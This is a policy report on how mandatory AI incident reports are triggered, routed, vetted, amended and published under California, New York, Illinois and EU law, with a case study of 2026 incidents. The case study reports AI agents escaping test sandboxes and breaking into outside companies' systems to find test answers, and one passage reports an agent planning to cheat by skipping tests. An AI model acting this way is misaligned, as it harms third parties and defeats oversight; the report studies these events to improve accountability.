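# Mandatory incident reporting for AI systems: how reports are routed, checked, amended and published

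## What is a mandatory incident report, and what happens to it after filing?

A mandatory incident reporting scheme legally requires named parties to tell an authority about defined events, and sets rules for what happens to their reports. Nuclear plants, airlines and drug makers have long worked under such schemes. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have now written similar duties for companies that build advanced AI. The rules for handling reports matter because an authority may receive a report on time and still not learn what happened.

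For example, on 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Then it moved off again, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required companies like Cruise to report such a crash within one day of learning of it, and to update the report on the tenth day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, signed in September 2024, the company filed reports on 3 October and 11 October. Both left out the dragging, although the form asked for post-crash details, and Cruise first described it in an updated report on 3 November. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video of the crash that it had requested from Cruise. The company had handed over video on 3 October, before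 filing its first report, so the agency already had footage of the dragging when that report arrived. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also amended four reports on other, low-speed crashes, which NHTSA attached to the order.

### The stages of a report's life

The Cruise report went through six stages: trigger, filing, routing, vetting, amendment and public release. Reporting schemes differ considerably in how they handle each stage.

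The trigger is the event, and the knowledge of it, that starts the duty to report and its deadline. For Cruise, it was notice of a listed type of crash. The EU's AI Act calls the reportable event a "serious incident", while the California and New York laws call it a "critical safety incident". An important difference between definitions is whether they include near misses, which are events that could have caused the harm a scheme is concerned with but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU definition is based mainly on harm that has already happened. California's also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

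Without a clear trigger for reporting, each company decides for itself which incidents count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that vague definitions produce inconsistent reports and that broad ones make serious cases harder to spot. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so it has an interest in narrow reporting duties. But the Stanford researchers Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also think broad or ambiguous requirements could overwhelm a system with poor reports.

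The initial report usually has a short deadline and often lacks facts that nobody has established yet. If the law sets no deadline, the authority may hear about the event from the news, or too late to act. But a deadline can also be too short for the information required. The Frontier Model Forum objects to timelines that assume the company has already found the root cause.

Routing is the path a report takes from the reporter to the officials who can act on it. Cruise filed directly with NHTSA. Other schemes use an intermediary, a body or company that receives, holds or forwards the report. Bad routing leaves related reports with different bodies. Under the AI Act, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, while reports about general-purpose models that the Act classes as a systemic risk go to the EU's AI Office. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*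 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports. A fault that occurs once in each of five countries could look like five unrelated accidents.

Vetting covers the checks that follow filing. The simplest is a completeness check, which tests whether the reporter has supplied every required item or explained its absence. This would probably not have caught Cruise, which filled in the narrative box but ended its account too early. Checking whether a report is true takes evidence from outside the report, which in this case was the video. If nobody checks, the report's reliability depends on the company's willingness to incriminate itself. An authority may do the checking itself or rely on others, such as an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside body that assesses a developer's safety practices.

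An amended report, which some schemes call a supplemental or follow-up report, is any later filing that adds to or corrects the initial one. A retraction withdraws a report because the event proved not to be reportable. Without amendments, the file would keep the initial explanation, which can easily be wrong for AI incidents. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which came to suspect that several training changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. A report filed within a day would have needed amending to include this explanation.

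Public release means publishing individual reports, summaries or totals, often after redaction, the removal of protected material such as trade secrets or personal data. Publication lets people outside the authority learn from the reports. It may also change how companies behave. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research on US mining, where injuries declined after the law required companies to include mine safety records in their reports to investors. Mengesha and colleagues find no duty in the EU, California or New York AI rules to make incident reports public.

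### What the reports are for

Authorities collect reports to respond to emergencies, to learn, and to hold someone accountable. A scheme designed well for one of these purposes tends to serve the others badly.

Emergency responders need information quickly, even if it is incomplete. US nuclear plants therefore have separate duties to notify the regulator immediately and to file a written "licensee event report" later. *Event Report Guidelines* (LaFlamme, 2024) covers both. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2000) revised its rules, it lengthened reporting times to match when it needs the information for prompt action, and it cut reports of events with little safety significance. There is still disagreement about which events require immediate notification. The NRC rejected the argument, made by commenters on later guidance, that immediate notifications exist so that it can keep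 others informed and decide whether to respond, and that events already over did not fit that purpose.

Learning from incidents requires candid, detailed reports, including reports of events that ended well. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 on civil aviation states that the sole objective of reporting is to prevent accidents, and "not to attribute blame or liability". Aviation staff must report significant occurrences within 72 hours, and the European Parliament's summary also describes a voluntary channel. The regulation requires authorities to remove identities from reports and applies "just culture", roughly the principle that people should not suffer for reporting honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, takes this as evidence that the law can require people to report incidents without punishing them for doing so.

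Incident reporting that is meant to hold companies accountable requires names, facts that will stand up in a dispute, and a penalty. NHTSA's crash-reporting order is an example. Each day of non-compliance with the order counts as a separate violation. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise put the company under at least two years of extra oversight, with quarterly meetings and regular reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. The penalty was for Cruise's reporting, and NHTSA kept its separate investigation of the driving system open.

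Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine US industries, from dams to pesticides, and concluded that systems with both a learning and an accountability goal are rare in practice. For example, people who fear a fine will not report to a voluntary scheme run by a regulator that can issue one. They suggest building several systems with one goal each. European aviation broadly fits this finding, since its reporting is compulsory but serves only prevention. A common compromise is a use restriction, which limits how courts or enforcers may use a report against the party that filed it. This makes it less risky for a company to be candid, but it may leave an injured person with less to rely on.

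### Voluntary reports and news databases

A voluntary scheme doesn't legally require anyone to report, so its operator has to encourage reports, usually by promising confidentiality. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mandatory reporting with NASA's confidential scheme for aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight more voluntary programmes, according to Wei and Heim, with separate ones for groups such as pilots, dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. Separate programmes are useful because different people see different parts of an event. In a study Wei and Heim cite of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the agency's database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

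AI developers have a small voluntary channel of their own. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for safety and security. The Forum would leave most near misses to such channels. Gailmard and colleagues would also limit mandatory reporting at first to narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. The weakness of voluntary reporting is that a company can withhold its most embarrassing near misses.

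Public databases need no cooperation from companies because their operators work mostly from the news. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them. The database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor, which held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) at the same date. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which language models sort about 1,000 news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

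These collections are useful, and for most AI harms they are the only public record. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is included only if someone detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the database's maintainers then find the report and judge it to be in scope. A fatal driverless car crash meets all these conditions, while a credit-scoring model that quietly marks down certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably meets none.

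The same researchers also tried to count US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. Their own estimate for the year was about 4 million conversations, scaled up mainly from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users. A bad reply is also much less serious than a death, but a count based on press reports could not have come close to the estimate.

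The databases also contain little information about causes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, repeats a common criticism that media reports hold too little technical detail for other developers to avoid the same mistake. The database's editors have invited companies to respond publicly, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had a response. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them to investors.

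### Who holds the evidence about an AI incident

Most modern AI products run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that take a lot of data and computing power to train and can be used in many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. Under the new laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains models above a legally set computing threshold. A deployer is an organisation that uses or offers an AI system built on another company's model, such as a bank whose customer-service chatbot runs on a model it did not train. (In the AI Act, the company that supplies the system is called the "provider".) One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

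The person harmed in an incident sees the result, but usually only the companies have the records that explain it. Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence an investigator would want into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. The logs may include the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought showed a plan to cheat by skipping the software tests. Someone who saw only the final result could have thought the agent had passed honestly. Public databases rarely contain such material, and Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep it and give it to investigators on request.

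Regulators know less about AI systems than the companies they oversee. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, observe that the organisations developing and deploying frontier systems have significant access to the information needed to manage their risks. Gailmard and colleagues describe authorities with little in-house expertise and little visibility into systems that companies protect as trade secrets. This gap is the main argument for making AI reports compulsory, and also for checking them, since the company that writes the report controls most of the evidence needed to test it.

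The developer's logs record what the model did, but they can miss harm that happens elsewhere. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the downstream effects of agents, AI systems that act on their own in the world, could be invisible to the companies monitoring them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer may therefore have a complete log of an incident but not know it occurred until a deployer or victim tells them.

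## What must AI developers report under laws already passed?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report incidents, but only some of these duties apply in December 2026. California's duty took effect in January 2026, and the EU's duty for the most powerful general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The New York and Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027. A second EU duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, but it will probably produce no reports before December 2027 because the EU has postponed the rules it depends on.

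The state laws share most of their wording. They require frontier developers to report incidents. Deployers and victims can file reports as members of the public, but they don't have to.

### What counts as an incident in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

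- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

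Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

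The threshold for reporting is high. If someone stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it under the first item until the theft led to an injury. An autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $200 million and hurt nobody would probably not qualify under the second, because the definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion. The act does not make explicit whether a catastrophic risk that materialises on a smaller scale counts.

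The deception item is the only one that covers near misses. It applies only when a model deceives its own developer, so deceiving a customer is not enough. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exception, developers would have to report the results of their own safety tests, which might discourage them from testing. Deception during an ordinary coding test could still be reportable, because that test wasn't designed to elicit it. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and the act gives no examples or measure of such risk.

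SB 53's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly. Their definition includes theft of weights that leads to property damage, and the model need not be a frontier model. This helps determine which employees are protected but does not change what the company must report.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

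### California's deadlines and form

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, which leaves some doubt about whether a developer that has already told the police must still report to Cal OES.

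The act doesn't define "discovering". This matters most for deception, where a developer might spend weeks studying the logs before it concludes that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk. The developer could argue that the 15 days began only when it reached that conclusion.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report confidentially. The act requires the reporting mechanism to include four items:

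- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could supply all four items in one paragraph. The statute does not require the developer to name the model, give the cause, say how many people were harmed or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. Some of these facts would naturally appear in the description, and Cal OES could ask for them.

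The item on internal use is valuable because companies use models internally before releasing them, when outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem. Large frontier developers (those whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year) must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries cover assessments of risk rather than incidents, but a developer might use one to describe a near miss that falls outside the four reportable events.

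### What happens to a Californian report after filing

SB 53 contains little about what happens to a report after it is submitted. Most of this is in three short clauses on amendment, review and public access.

In California, a frontier developer that learns more about an incident after its initial report "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to. It could file an honest but incomplete account and never add to it, even after finding the cause. Cruise, by contrast, had to update its crash report.

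The act limits this freedom somewhat by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. The prohibition would cover some statements in incident reports, but it excludes those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A sensible first explanation that turns out to be wrong is therefore lawful, and it stays in the file unless the developer volunteers a correction. SB 53 has no separate procedure for retractions, so a developer that later decides an event was not reportable would presumably file an amended report.

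Under the second clause, Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. The act doesn't describe what a review involves or require Cal OES to check that reports are complete, so a one-line description could pass. It also sets no deadline for finishing a review and doesn't require Cal OES to ask the developer about gaps. The reporting section neither requires developers to keep logs nor gives Cal OES power to demand them.

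Cal OES may well do more than the minimum. An expert told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. That seems right, given how much the statute leaves to those agencies.

The developer's own staff may be a better check than the review because, unlike Cal OES, they may have seen the logs. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act, which would include failing to report an incident.

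Cal OES and the Attorney General may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 does not itself require them to share reports. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the law would not require Cal OES to pass the developer's report to federal health or security officials.

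The third clause exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so Cal OES can refuse a journalist or researcher who asks for one. The California Legislature justified this by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Both are good reasons to withhold some reports, at least for a while, but the exemption covers every report and has no end date.

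Instead of individual reports, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor anonymised and aggregated information once a year, beginning on 1 January 2027. This covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it leaves out reports from the public that the agency chose not to review. Anonymising the information is also difficult because there are few frontier developers. If three companies each reported one incident, Cal OES could hardly describe what went wrong without hinting at which company was responsible. If it left out those details, other developers would learn that incidents had occurred but not how to avoid them.

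The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company big enough to be liable. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the act if they fail to do so.

Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting scheme as a substitute if the scheme is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chose the federal scheme would comply with California's law by complying with the federal one. The federal scheme need not send reports to California, so if Congress passed one of the bills now before it and Cal OES designated the resulting scheme, the state could stop receiving some reports.

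### How New York and Illinois differ

According to CalMatters, New York Governor Kathy Hochul credited SB 53 as the basis for the state's own law, signed in December 2025. Legislators then replaced the New York law's text to bring it closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) lists the same four reportable events as California's law, and its *Reporting* (2026), section 1422 of the state's General Business Law, lists the same four items for a report. As in California, amending a report is optional, and the office that receives reports must review them, but the law states no test for that review.

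The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger covers a developer that keeps investigating to avoid reaching a conclusion. A developer might claim that the word "or" lets it wait for its own determination, but that reading would give the second trigger almost no effect. The separate duty to report imminent danger within 24 hours is the same as California's.

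The lack of a duty to amend matters more when the deadline is shorter. A developer may have a reasonable idea of what happened after 15 days, but after three days it will often know only that an incident occurred. New York does not require it to report what it learns later.

Developers send reports to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office must consider sending them to the Attorney General, and a report that it forwards to another government body stays exempt from public disclosure. A developer that complies through an equivalent federal scheme must send New York copies of its federal reports at the same time, a requirement that California's version lacks. The office's first yearly report is due from 1 January 2028, a year later than California's. It must include any recommended updates to the law, which could include changes to the definition of a critical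 safety incident.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that replaced the original text, allows penalties against large frontier developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its operating costs. This partly addresses the concern about resources, since the office does not have to rely on general taxation to hire people who can understand the reports. The bill has no whistleblower section like California's.

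Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

Illinois also gives developers 72 hours, but the period starts only once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which removes the ambiguity in New York's wording. The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and both must review the report. The Attorney General, who can sue developers for late or missing reports, will therefore have the reports from the start. Illinois also omits California's "subject to" wording from its 24-hour duty,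 so warning the police about imminent danger does not appear to replace the 72-hour report.

Illinois sets the same penalties as New York and, like New York, charges large developers for the cost of administering its act. The act's whistleblower protections are similar to California's. The first yearly report is due by 1 January 2029.

Illinois's law is most unusual in requiring an annual independent audit of each large frontier developer, beginning in 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, no financial interest in the developer, and access to all the material it reasonably needs. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report.

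The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would probably still look at incidents, because the safety framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. The audit could find that a company has no working process for detecting incidents, but it would not necessarily check whether a particular report was accurate. However, Illinois says that any federal scheme replacing its own must require independent audits of incident reporting itself.

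From January 2027, a developer active in all three states may have to report the same incident to four offices. None of the three laws requires the states to compare the reports they receive.

### The EU's duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the models whose failure could do the widest damage. According to the law firm Cooley, the obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, which makes this the first of the duties described here to apply.

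"Without undue delay" is vague. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can choose to sign, gives it specific deadlines in Commitment 9. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide for companies, sets them out by type of incident:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
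- ten days for a person's death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

For infrastructure and deaths, reasonable suspicion that the model was a cause is enough.

After the initial report, the provider must send updated information every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with all the required information within 60 days of resolving it. If an incident took ten weeks to resolve, the AI Office would receive an initial report, two updates and then a final report. This timetable allows for a slow investigation, like OpenAI's into its GPT-4o update, without delaying the first warning. Its weakness is that a provider can avoid the final report indefinitely by not considering the incident resolved, although it must keep sending updates.

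The EU rules cover much that California's omit. A single death is reportable even if it involved no loss of control or theft of weights. Stolen weights are reportable even if no one is hurt, whereas a California developer has to report the theft only if someone is. California's rules better cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer without causing harm or a security breach. Such an incident does not clearly fit any of the EU categories.

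The Code also has less force than a statute. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance, though providers can rely on an adequate code to help demonstrate compliance. A provider that has not signed the Code must still report under Article 55, but is not bound by the Code's fixed timetable.

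### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) covers a different group of companies, the providers of high-risk AI systems. These systems include AI used for sensitive purposes, such as remote biometric identification, and safety components in some regulated products. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national product-safety regulator, of the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The longest it can take is 15 days, counted from when it learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does. More severe incidents have shorter deadlines. A provider may send an incomplete initial report and follow it with a complete one.

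Under Article 73, the reporting period can start when a deployer learns of an incident, whereas under the US state laws it depends only on what the developer knows. Article 73 therefore gives providers a reason to make sure their customers tell them about problems promptly.

Companies expected to comply with the EU's high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by existing product legislation.

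The amendment postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 73, which applies only to high-risk systems. Article 73 will therefore most likely be formally in force in December 2026 but apply to no systems, although the amending regulation does not state this explicitly.

Many systems may remain exempt from Article 73's reporting duty even after December 2027. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new rules start. If a company sells one unit before then, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. An unchanged recruitment tool first sold in 2026 could therefore cause a serious incident in 2029 that would not have to be reported under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For machinery,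 the Commission must instead write requirements reflecting Article 73 into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

The July amendment also changed where some reports go. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the system's own provider or another company in its corporate group, and for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these two categories will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include AI related to products under existing EU safety legislation and some systems that police forces and financial institutions provide.

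This partly addresses the problem of related reports going to different bodies. If a model developer sells its own recruitment tool across Europe, the AI Office will receive incident reports from every country. But if another company builds a similar tool on the same model, its reports will still go to national authorities. The AI Office must forward relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider, or its legal representative, is based. The amendment does not mention the authority in the country where the harm occurred, which may need the information more urgently.

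The AI Office will have far stronger powers to check reports about the systems it supervises than the US state laws provide. It can demand information, inspect premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to preserve data or give it access to an AI system. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests risks a fine. These powers will let the AI Office check a company's account against the company's own evidence, if it has enough staff. The regulation requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources but does not specify an amount.

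The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the companies' names and any penalties, so the public might learn of an incident that led to enforcement. There is no similar duty to publish the incident reports.

The European Commission has issued draft guidance on Article 73 and a draft reporting form. It took comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has finalised either document since the delay. According to A&O Shearman, another law firm, the draft guidance does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. Those models have a separate reporting template.

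The table compares the five duties at each stage of a report's life.

| Stage | California (SB 53) | New York (section 1422) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU general-purpose models (Article 55 and Code) | EU high-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 | Probably December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
| Trigger | Discovery of one of four critical safety incidents | Determination or reasonable belief that one of the same four has occurred | Reasonable belief that one of the same four has occurred | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system |
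| Initial report | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | At most 15 days; less for severe incidents |
| Routing | Cal OES; any appropriate authority for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; any appropriate authority for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; any appropriate authority for imminent danger | AI Office | National authority, or AI Office for some systems |
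| Vetting | Mandatory review, no stated test | Mandatory review, no stated test | Mandatory review by both recipients, no stated test | Code requires detail to match severity | AI Office can demand information and inspect the companies it supervises |
| Amendment | Optional | Optional | Optional | Updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Complete report follows an incomplete one |
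| Public release | No individual reports; yearly totals from January 2027 | No individual reports; yearly totals from January 2028 | No individual reports; yearly totals by January 2029 | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |

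## How did the reporting laws fare in the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's computer systems. California's reporting duty was then six months old, and the EU's was almost a year old. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from company announcements, journalists and a lawsuit, not from the reporting laws. California decided that the best-known incident fell below its reporting threshold.

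### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they gained access to it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

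On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion by AI agents earlier that week and had told law enforcement. The company could reconstruct much of what the agents did from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was behind them or whether anybody could download that model.

OpenAI's technical report says the company contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

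Hugging Face knew about the attack several days before OpenAI did, but only OpenAI had the records that could identify the models. California's law requires a report only from the developer, which in this case was OpenAI.

OpenAI told the public within about a day of making the connection, which is faster than California's 15 days, the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow, or the EU Code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because all of these periods start only when the company knows of an incident or has good reason to suspect one.

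### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier signs that its test environment was failing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

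On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and removed the agents' access. On 6 July it told the software's maker about the weakness the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May.

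If the law had required a report within 72 hours of the 5 July discovery, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. It might not have prevented the break-in, because an official would have had to read it quickly and see a danger that OpenAI's own managers had missed. But having to describe the incident to an outsider might have made someone at OpenAI ask what the agents had been doing and whether anyone had seen it before.

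### Incidents at other companies, and more at OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models breaking into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to conceal their actions. The July disclosure covered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

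CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during testing. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had done the same. The Indian Express reported that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

OpenAI's other incidents came out more slowly than the Hugging Face one. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there. Reuters revealed this in early September and reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. CNA adds that OpenAI acknowledged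 an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after others had reported it.

The table shows how long the public waited in each case where at least an approximate delay is known. The delays given for Anthropic and Meta come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, which says both companies reported incidents months after they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
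|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 3 days; 8 days |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | Late May 2026 | August 2026 | Over two months |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Early September 2026 | Months |
| OpenAI agents share files over the public internet | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About 5 months |
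| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| Claude models enter outside systems | Months before disclosure | 30 July to 9 September 2026 | Months |
| Meta model enters another company's systems | Months before disclosure | August 2026 | Months |

The delay was shortest when the victim had already gone public. Hugging Face's announcement may have left OpenAI little choice but to disclose the break-in, though it was also the most serious of OpenAI's incidents and the company might have disclosed it quickly anyway. The owner of a dormant wiki is much less likely than Hugging Face to notice an intrusion, investigate it and publish the results.

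### Why California's law did not cover the break-in

California said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Comparing the incident with the law's four reportable events shows why.

The item on access to model weights applies only if there is a death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported either from the Hugging Face attack, so the item would not apply even if the agents had copied a model's weights.

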